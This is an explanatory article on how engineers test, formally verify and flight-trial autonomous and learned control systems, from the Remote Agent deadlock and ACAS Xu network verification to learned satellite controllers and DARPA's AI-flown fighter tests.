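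This prior cannot support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, however many miles it drives without a death, because the assessor specified nothing about lower rates. A single death also greatly increases the miles needed. To show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with the 90 percent prior needs about 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. The increase is this large because, under the prior, a car that meets the goal could be nearly perfect, and a death would be extremely unlikely with such a car.

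Weapons have looser reliability targets, so the number of trials needed is more manageable. Suppose reviewers want to show that a drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than one attack in 1,000, and the developers aimed for one in 10,000. The classical method needs about 3,000 trials without such an error. If the reviewers start out 90 percent confident that the developers met their goal, about 830 are enough.

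The reviewers should then ask what the 90 percent is based on. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. That is reasonable for a circuit that stops a car, but a newly trained target recogniser has few comparable predecessors, and its developer's enthusiasm does not make up for that. In that case I expect careful reviewers would start nearer 10 percent, and the same claim would take about 5,700 clean trials.

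*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results count only for the version tested, so a retrained system needs new evidence. But Zhao and colleagues show how some of the old evidence can still be used. If version A of the car has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, B needs 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than A did. An army that retrains its drones every few weeks would have to be very sure that each update makes them no worse.

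Poor records can also invalidate the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerous overestimates of a system's reliability. Even better logs can't show what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. If a monitor makes a drone break off an attack, engineers have to reconstruct whether the drone was about to hit a bus or a tank.

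### One landing, identical drones and an enemy

All these formulas depend on the trials resembling real use. A planetary landing happens once, in a place where nobody has run a trial. Engineers can drop a parachute on Earth and fire an engine on a stand, but 299 successes in either test would not show that the whole descent will work 99 percent of the time. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a figure for another. Earlier landings help a little, though each used a different spacecraft. Even if they were repeats of the same trial, the simplest Bayesian rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance of another success after n successes, so nine good landings would leave a 1 in 11 chance of failure.

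Drones are built in thousands, and hours flown by any copy are evidence about the software they all share. But the copies also share its faults, so flights under the same conditions are not independent trials. Suppose an army flies 30 missions with ten identical drones each, and nothing goes wrong. If the 300 flights were independent, they would support a claim of 99 percent success, at 95 percent confidence. If all ten drones on a mission succeed or fail together, depending on the light and the terrain, the army has run only 30 trials, and at the same confidence level the failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where one failure makes the next more or less likely.

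Shared faults matter even more in use. If each of twenty drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle on a mission, and their errors are independent, a mission might occasionally have one drone make a mistake. But if the 1 percent comes from a certain evening light that makes their shared network misidentify vehicles, all twenty will attack the wrong vehicles in about one mission in 100 and make no errors in the rest. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but a commander could plan for occasional single errors and would be appalled if every drone failed at once.

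An enemy breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same. Suppose a drone's recogniser fails only when a lorry carries a particular pattern of netting, which one lorry in 10,000 does. The recogniser would probably pass 3,000 random trials, and the testers could truthfully report a failure rate below one in 1,000. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and hangs that netting on every lorry, the recogniser fails every time. More random trials would have been a slow way to find the flaw, so testers also need to attack the system deliberately.

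### What a million simulations add

Computers can now run many more tests than was feasible in 1993. Three million simulated landings without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the software fails in fewer than one in a million simulated landings. But if the engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simulator omits something that would wreck the real landing, they should still assume a risk of about 1 in 100.

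Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and argued that cheap simulation had eased the shortage of tests, so the main doubt had moved to the test equipment and the program that checks whether each answer is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

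Simulation works best where engineers have good data about the real environment. Before regulators accepted ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision, researchers tested it in simulated encounters between aircraft. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, near-collisions occurred in about 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X, compared with 4.4 with the older system, TCAS. The absolute rates depend on how realistic the encounters are, but the comparison is more reliable because both systems faced the same encounters.

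### Searching for failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful cases. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for trouble instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tried it on prototypes of ACAS X, without needing to see inside the software:

1. The simulator sets up two aircraft on converging paths.
2. At each step, a search program chooses how the pilots fly when they are not obeying a warning.
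3. It loses points for unlikely manoeuvres, and loses more at the end according to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
4. It repeats the encounter up to 2,000 times, concentrating on choices that scored well.

The search returns the most likely sequence of events it could find that leads to a near-collision. Without the penalty for unlikely manoeuvres, the search would mostly find pilots swerving into each other at the last moment, which no warning system can prevent.

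The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages between pairs of aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb instruction, so they approached each other at the same height. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

The search program was designed to cause near-collisions, and many of the ones it found required very unusual flying, so 18 in 100 is not an estimate of the collision rate. To estimate a rate, engineers need random trials or a method such as importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. If severe gusts occur on one flight in 10,000 and 5 percent of simulated gusts cause a crash, gusts add one crash per 200,000 flights. Engineers can't make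 this correction for an enemy's new tactics, because they don't know how often those tactics will occur.

Researchers have since used stress testing on learned components. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), a search alters the images a network receives until the controller fails. Hobbs and colleagues stress-tested their learned satellite controller before flight.

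Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for cases where only one failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. A drone's developers could use the same technique to find failures introduced by retraining.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The program found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

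## Mathematical proof of autonomous software

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a system can fail in a given way. The proof covers every case that a model of the system allows, including cases no tester would think of. Its weakness is that the model may leave out part of the real machine.

### Two tasks and six states

In model checking, a program explores every state a modelled system can reach and checks whether a stated property holds. Suppose a spacecraft's computer runs two tasks at once. The imaging task takes control of the camera, then the data recorder. The downlink task, which sends pictures to Earth, takes the recorder first and then the camera, so that no new picture arrives halfway through. Each task keeps any device it has taken until it finishes.

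| State | Imaging task holds | Downlink task holds | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | 2 or 4 |
| 2 | camera | nothing | 3 or 6 |
| 3 | camera and recorder | nothing | 1 |
| 4 | nothing | recorder | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | nothing | recorder and camera | 1 |
| 6 | camera | recorder | none |

In state 6, each task is waiting for something the other holds, so neither can continue. This is a deadlock, and the model checker prints the steps that lead to it. If the programmer makes both tasks take the camera first, only five states remain, and in each of them at least one task can continue. The checker has then proved that these two tasks cannot deadlock.

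Tests could easily miss the fault. If each task starts once an hour at a random moment, with a millisecond between its two steps, the deadlock occurs about once every 1.8 million hours.

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. As Pecheur explains in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, a system of K processes with N states each can have up to N^K states, so ten tasks with ten states each can have 10 billion. Some model checkers process sets of states together and can handle 10^50 states or more, though not for every system. Otherwise, engineers have to simplify the model until it fits in the computer's memory, which may remove the fault they are looking for.

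### The Remote Agent

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology. One of its experiments was the Remote Agent, software that operated the spacecraft using goals instead of a list of timed commands. Controllers could ask it to run the engine for at most 12 hours and take navigation pictures every day. A planner turned such goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out by running many tasks at once, and a third component diagnosed faults.

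In April and May 1997, during development, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the SPIN model checker to check part of the executive. Reducing about 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, according to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The group checked whether a task always releases its claims on equipment before it ends, and whether tasks find out if a condition they depend on, such as the camera being on, no longer holds.

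SPIN took no more than about 20 seconds per model, and the group found five errors. Four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways, and the fifth merely made some code run twice. The programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. One was in a background task that sleeps until something changes:

1. The task checks for new events, finds none and is about to sleep.
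2. Before it does, a condition on the spacecraft changes and the software sends a wake-up signal.
3. The signal has no effect, because the task is still awake.
4. The task goes to sleep and misses the change.

The group suggested putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, a protected stretch of code, so that nothing could happen between them.

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By about seven the next morning, California time, it had failed to switch off the ion engine when expected. The spacecraft was in no danger, and controllers collected data and stopped the experiment. They had found the cause by late afternoon, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues. Two threads of the executive (sequences of instructions running at the same time) were each waiting for a signal from the other.

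The deadlock had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 runs without a deadlock would put its chance below one in 1,000 per run, but only if timing in flight resembled timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues point out that small differences in the operating environment can change the order in which tasks run.

The engineers quickly wrote a correction. Mission managers decided not to send it, because it had not been tested enough and a second deadlock seemed very unlikely. On the Friday, the uncorrected software ran a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining 30 percent of the experiment's objectives.

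That same day, the Ames group obtained the source code and tried to find the error over the weekend without help from the flight team. They knew only that it involved communication between two processes. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 questionable lines, and gave them to the others without saying where they suspected the error was. On Sunday morning, the others had a model. Java PathFinder, a tool that translates Java programs for SPIN, found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

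The error had the same form as the sleeping-task error from 1997. One thread had checked for a signal, missed it and gone to sleep. This similarity helped the group, because members of both teams recognised the pattern. The weekend study therefore shows that a model checker can confirm a well-placed suspicion. The 1997 study is better evidence that a model checker can discover errors, since nobody then knew what to look for.

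### Why the earlier check did not prevent the deadlock

Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended. The Ames group had set out to evaluate the method, not to approve the software for flight, and it lacked the resources to model the whole executive. Its result was correct for the code it covered. But no one had searched later code for an error already known on the project, which would have taken far less effort than a full proof.

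*Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, uses the case to argue for checking finished code as well as designs. A design is rarely detailed enough to show a missing critical section, so a proof about the design would not have caught this one.

The Remote Agent consisted of general reasoning engines and descriptions of the particular spacecraft, and the testers concentrated on the descriptions. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, the flight team (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) recommends formal proof for the engines, which stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions can share the cost. Pecheur adds that a correct engine and a correct description can still make a bad system, for example one that fails to recognise a fault.

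### Proofs about neural networks

To verify a neural network, engineers choose a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A program called a verifier then tries either to prove that the output has this property for every input in the region or to find an input for which it does not.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses a neural network that lands a simulated rocket on a platform at sea. Its nine inputs include the rocket's position, speed and tilt. Under one rule, whenever the rocket tilts between 6 and 20 degrees to one side and is not rotating back, at least one of two steering commands must be positive, the direction meant to counter the tilt. Infinitely many states meet these conditions, so testing cannot check them all.

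A proof is possible because each unit in such a network is either on, and outputs a positive sum, or off, and outputs zero. For each combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values. Each unit can double the number of combinations, so the rocket network, with 100 units, has up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

Verifiers avoid checking most combinations of active and inactive units by calculating bounds. Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. Its first unit outputs x when x is positive, its second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier must prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a quick bound on the total is 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases.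 If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the total is again at most 1, which completes the proof.

The best verifiers repeat this bounding and splitting thousands of times on graphics processors. They need to split only the units that could be either on or off within the region. A larger network or a wider region usually has more of these units, and the bounds also loosen from layer to layer.

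### From days to two minutes

Researchers developed many of these methods on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and a Stanford group trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 units, takes five inputs describing the two aircraft's relative position, directions and speeds, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. Under one rule, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

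In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, which adapted a standard method for linear problems to delay deciding whether a unit was on or off until necessary. They wrote ten rules for the networks. The usual set of tests applies four rules to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

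*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers have now settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the network obeyed its designers' rule in 139 checks and found an input that broke the rule in each of the other 47. Developers can use these inputs to reproduce the failures.

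Neural networks that process images are much harder to verify. On two such networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best verifier settled 160 of 200 checks. On a set chosen to include difficult cases, it settled 38 of 60.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers marked one of the winning verifier's answers as incorrect, and 94 from the verifier that came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier declares a property proved, users have to trust the verifier. The organisers therefore want each such answer to eventually come with a proof that a separate program can check.

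### From one decision to a whole flight

A network that gives a sensible command in every state may still steer a vehicle into danger. Each command moves the vehicle, the new position goes back into the network, and small effects add up. A proof about the flight therefore has to include the vehicle's motion.

One approach is to calculate a box that contains every state the vehicle could be in after one step, and then start the next step from that box. The box always includes some states the vehicle cannot reach, and this excess accumulates. If every step widened the box by 5 percent more than it should, the box would be about seven times its correct width after 40 steps. It might then overlap an obstacle that the vehicle would never touch, and the verifier could not establish whether the vehicle was safe.

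Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their new verifier with five others on 12 standard problems. It certified a network that controls the direction a vehicle points over 30 steps in 3.5 seconds. None of the six could certify a small four-rotor drone over 50 steps, or a spacecraft docking in two dimensions over 40. (Two of them could not accept these problems at all.)

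Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, worked with Stanford researchers to prove that a network controlling a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions always docks it without crashing if it starts within a limited region. The proof has to cover docking as well as crashing, because a craft that never moves also never crashes. This result is compatible with the earlier result, since each concerns a particular network, starting region and method of proof. Hobbs and colleagues say that such methods are limited to small, simple systems.

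Engineers can sometimes prove that a vehicle will settle where it should without following it step by step. They look for a quantity, a little like energy, that falls at every step until the vehicle gets there. A proof about a single step then covers the whole flight. In the 2026 competition, two verifiers resolved all 80 checks of this kind for a simulated four-rotor drone, proving 68 and refuting 12. To make the problem manageable, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to imitate them.

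Where the learned controller is too complex to prove, engineers can instead prove a simple backup controller that overrides it.

### An attack on a partly proved helicopter

Proofs can also limit the damage from software that hasn't been proved correct. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter that attackers had easily taken over. They later did the same for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a crew.

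The HACMS helicopter's mission computer ran on seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code that controls which programs can reach which parts of memory. The kernel's developers had written a proof that its code meets its specification, and a computer had checked every step. This let the HACMS engineers leave ordinary camera software on board without proving it correct, by confining it to its own compartment.

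In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the helicopter's computers and let them start from inside the camera's compartment. They could not break out of it or disrupt the flight controls.

The trial is useful because real attackers don't have to respect the assumptions of a proof. However, a hostile state could spend far longer than six weeks on an attack. The trial also covered only intrusion, and even perfect separation between compartments does not prevent other failures, such as a helicopter flying into a hill.

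### Cheaper proofs

Verifying the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years, more work than most projects could take on. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs about software, which could reduce that work. If a bug in the software violates the property being proved, someone has to fix the bug before the proof can succeed.

If an AI model writes a proof that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives, nobody has to trust the model for the proof to count. A separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if one does not follow. People still have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is worth proving.

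Such a proof would rule out a common and dangerous kind of bug, but it would not have caught the Remote Agent's deadlock, which needed two threads and involved no memory error. Faster proofs could help with the other problem in that case, which was unchecked code. If a proof takes hours of computing instead of months of expert work, a team can repeat it whenever the code changes and extend it to parts that nobody had time to check.

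### What a proof leaves open

Every proof about software relies on assumptions about the world in which the software runs. The proof of the seL4 kernel, for example, assumes that the processor behaves as specified. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read protected memory by exploiting the way processors execute some instructions before confirming that they should run. The seL4 proof does not cover such attacks.

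The description is harder to write for cameras. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers attached a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With only four inputs, the problem became easy, and several verifiers settled all 60 checks. Their proofs hold for every image the second network can generate, but if it cannot generate a wet taxiway at sunset, the proofs do not apply to a real aircraft in those conditions.

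The property may also be too weak. The ACAS Xu rule forbids "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on. A network that advised a hard left turn one second and a hard right the next would satisfy it.

The hardest property to specify is that a picture shows a tank, because a verifier needs an exact description of the inputs and nobody can define the set of all pictures that show a tank. Researchers therefore usually prove only that small changes to one labelled picture will not change the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues include results for a network trained on small colour photographs in a way that makes proofs easier. It labelled 57 percent of the test pictures correctly. For 35 percent of the test pictures, a verifier could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to about 3 percent. A similar network labelled 84 percent correctly,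 and 66 percent could be proved to stay correct under changes of less than 1 percent.

Moving the camera a few metres to the left can change the picture of a tank far more than that. Another set of problems in the competition covers camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three verifiers settled 99 of the 100 checks in that set.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements are about objects, distances and rules, not pixels. They propose that the learned part of a system should produce an explicit list of what is there, along with its certainty, so that engineers can apply proofs to the software that uses the list. For an armed drone, such a proof could show that the software never attacks an object listed as a civilian lorry. Engineers would still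 have to test whether the learned part lists lorries correctly.

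## Trials in simulation, on the ground and in flight

A proof or simulation covers only what engineers put into the model. Engineers find what is missing by replacing parts of the model with real equipment, a few at a time, until they fly the whole system. They call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in reality the simulation-to-reality gap. This gap matters most for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because they are usually trained entirely in a simulator.

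### Six stages of testing

Hobbs and colleagues describe a sequence of tests for spacecraft that starts with textbook equations and ends in orbit. Each stage can reveal faults that the earlier ones could not:

| Stage | What is real | New faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the control program, on an ordinary computer | A poor strategy, a badly chosen measure of success, rare combinations of conditions that defeat the controller |
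| Detailed simulation | The same program, with a model that engineers have checked against spacecraft data | Trouble when a motor reaches its limit or one subsystem disturbs another |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The flight computer | Late answers, mismatched message formats, too little memory |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control board, and some motors or sensors | Commands that the equipment carries out differently from the model |
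| Physical emulation | Movement in a laboratory | Cameras that lose their target, sensitivity to noise, trouble when two objects touch |
| Flight | Everything | Whatever nobody thought to model |

Engineers can run thousands of simple simulations before they spend money on equipment. Later tests are much slower. A hardware test that covers a 90-minute orbit takes 90 minutes, because real motors can't run faster than real time.

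In physical emulation, a robot arm or a small drone follows the path of a simulated spacecraft. One metre in the laboratory may represent 1,000 metres in space, so a one-centimetre error in the arm's position becomes a 10-metre error in the spacecraft's. This severely tests whether a controller can cope with noise. To test docking and repair, engineers float a robot on a cushion of air above a flat table, which removes most of the friction but allows movement in only one plane.

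### Why recorded data are not enough

Spacecraft engineers have often tested flight software by feeding it recorded data and checking the outputs. This shows that the software runs, but its decisions do not affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each command and sends back the result, so a bad decision changes the situation the software must handle next.

Suppose a satellite points 10 degrees to the right of its target. Every second, the controller reads the error and commands an equal turn the other way. Each turn takes one second, but the readings arrive a second late.

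| Second | True error | Error the controller reads | Turn it commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° right | 10° right | 10° left |
| 1 | 0° | 10° right | 10° left |
| 2 | 10° left | 0° | none |
| 3 | 10° left | 10° left | 10° right |
| 4 | 0° | 10° left | 10° right |
| 5 | 10° right | 0° | none |

The cycle starts again at second 6, and the satellite swings from side to side forever. Each command is correct for the reading the controller received, so a test with recorded readings would not reveal the fault. If the controller waited two seconds between commands, the satellite would stop on target after the first turn.

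### Pointing a sensor away from the Sun

In an experiment published in October 2026, Hobbs and colleagues took a learned controller through most of these stages and into orbit. The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun, while turning as little as possible. The neural network chose a direction to face, and the satellite's ordinary control system carried out the turn.

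The team trained the network on a textbook model and ran thousands of simulations, including stress tests. They then ran more detailed simulations, followed by ten tests on the flight processor. For the eight hardware tests, they added a twin of the satellite's control board, which drove real reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite when they speed up or slow down. They skipped physical emulation, mainly because the network did not use a camera.

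The ten processor tests exposed an error in the program that calculated the pointing commands. They also showed that the network was sending commands too often, before the satellite had settled from the last turn. This second problem resembles the swinging satellite above, and a test with recorded data could easily have missed it. The processor tests led the team to fix both problems, which thousands of earlier simulations had not done.

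In orbit, the network kept the sensor near the chosen direction until the Sun came close, then turned the sensor away. The satellite's orientation was usually within 5 degrees of what the simulations and ground tests gave. The largest differences came just after big turns, while the satellite was still settling.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the team produced the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion. It shows that the models represent the satellite's motion well, but not that anyone predicted this flight. The team acknowledges that nobody could know the starting position and motion precisely days or weeks ahead, so tests before a flight can give only trends and expected limits.

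The team also tried BetterNet, a program that estimates from activity inside the network whether the controller will meet its requirements. They fitted it to simulation results and applied it to the flight data. Its estimate began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite missed its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That is nearly six minutes of warning, enough to switch to another controller or tell an operator who is in contact.

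However, some conflict between the two requirements was predictable from geometry. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the chosen direction, any sensor position within 30 degrees of that direction is less than 45 degrees from the Sun, so no controller can satisfy both requirements. Engineers know the Sun's path in advance, so they could predict this with a short calculation, without looking inside the network. BetterNet would be more valuable if it could predict failures with no such obvious cause. One correct warning also does not show how often BetterNet would raise a false alarm.

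The task was also low-risk, because a pointing mistake could not cause a collision. The hardware tests did not include deliberately broken motors or sensors. The satellite experiment was also meant to test a program that overrides unsafe commands, but the team has not yet published those results.

### Other learned controllers in orbit

Engineers often narrow the simulation-to-reality gap by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. If the network is trained on many slightly different simulated satellites, the real one is more likely to fall within their range.

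The University of Würzburg used it for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15 percent either way and added sensor noise they had measured in a cold vacuum chamber. Their network commanded the reaction wheels itself, a more direct role than that of the network on the American satellite.

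The team first ran the network in orbit on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was passing over a ground station. It turned the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds, even though the team had tightened the safety limits after launch and restricted the wheels to less than a tenth of the speed allowed in training. The team then trained a new version with the tighter limits.

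The real wheels had faults that the simulator lacked. After the controller switched them on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and the three wheels often started responding at different times. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute when nothing had happened. The team left these faults out of the simulator to see whether the network could handle them without retraining. In every trial they report, the network still reached its target, though sometimes late.

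On 17 December the satellite made seven turns in a 15-minute run. The last six were identical, and the team repeated them in simulation. The turns took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle in orbit and, judging by the published data, just under 40 in simulation. The team judged the controller mainly by how steadily it pointed after settling, and on that measure orbit and simulation agreed much better. That is a reasonable measure for a satellite that holds still to take pictures. A spacecraft about to dock may not have an extra minute, so for docking the slower settling in orbit would matter more than the steadiness afterwards.

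(InnoCube also has no star tracker, an instrument that measures direction from the stars. The team calculated the pointing error from the satellite's own gyroscopes, so a slow drift in the gyroscopes would not show up as an error.)

Free-flying robots are harder to control because they have to move as well as turn. On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network fly an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to move around inside the International Space Station. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) found that the order of training greatly affected success in simulation, which they defined as the robot ending within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal. A network that practised on the full range of movements from the start succeeded in about 10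 percent of trials. One that began with a single easy movement and worked through 22 levels of difficulty succeeded in about 92 percent.

The laboratory tested the second network in NASA's simulator and on an air-cushion table before the flight. On the table, the robot drifted sideways and twisted slightly, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the limits for success. The laboratory could not use the table to test vertical movement or rotation about two of the three axes.

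In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes on the station. The robot left its dock, turned, moved half a metre and tried to redock. On the first attempt, its position error grew too large, so onboard software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked while the ground had lost its signal.

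The team could not establish why the first docking failed but suspects that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. One failure in eight is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1 percent to about 50 percent, so the flight neither confirms nor contradicts the simulated success rate. The network also flew less accurately than the standard controller, both in simulation and on the station. The laboratory is continuing because it can train a network for a new task in minutes to hours, whereas planning and checking one robotic operation on a servicing spacecraft can take a skilled operator days.

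### Dogfights with a pilot aboard

DARPA kept people in the aircraft so that it could test learned controllers in a far more dangerous task. Its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, tested them in dogfighting, or close combat between fighters. In August 2020 a learned program, or "agent", beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

The first real flights followed in December 2022 on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes agents from four developers fighting simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA had planned to test on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more. It reported no major problems, though the agents behaved somewhat differently in flight than in simulation.

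The team had made 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month the X-62A first fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which is little more than a second from meeting if that was their closing speed.

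Safety pilots on board could switch off the agent at any time. They never had to during the dogfights, but Kohler gives no figure for the other flights. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not disclose who won. The result would have helped to judge the agents' skill but would not have shown whether they were safe.

The software changed unusually quickly for aviation. Engineers updated it overnight and flew it the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Over the 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which let teams revise an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness questions.

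Revising the agents over the 21 flights was a good way to improve them quickly, but no version flew often enough to build up much of a record. Permission to fly depended on evidence that the trip system and the pilots could protect the aircraft, and that evidence does not apply to an aircraft without them.

The opponents were also easier than real ones. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A work had not included real sensors, uncooperative adversaries or contested environments. Later flights added a real infrared sensor. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that agents using its data made 27 interceptions in eight flights. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, identifies the target as a T-38 training jet.

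The Air Force has since moved the technology to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted fleet aircraft in Florida under human supervision. Mock dogfights had become routine by then, and the next aim is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

### Combat aircraft with nobody aboard

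The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. The two prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Because neither carries a safety pilot, their developers need other ways to limit the risk of a test.

The YFQ-44A was semi-autonomous from its first flight, reported in October 2025 (Losey, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, 2025). In February 2026 the companies announced that it had switched in flight between two autonomy programs, Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs*, 2026). This makes it possible to compare two programs on the same aircraft in the same weather, but an approval for the aircraft would then have to cover each program and the switch between them.

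In July the YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a small ladder of tests leading up to it:

1. The aircraft carried an inert missile, so that engineers could check how it handled.
2. Operators sent commands through the data link in a simulated environment, and engineers checked that the aircraft carried them out exactly.
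3. The aircraft fired a real missile at a "digital target", which existed only as data.

A digital target is a sensible choice for a first firing. It tests the link, the release and the aircraft's handling, but not whether the aircraft would recognise a real enemy or reject a decoy. The Air Force says that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that a human operator will always decide whether to release them. A trial could test that promise directly by cutting the link just before the operator decides and checking that the aircraft does not fire. The announcement does not mention such a trial or give figures for failed attempts.

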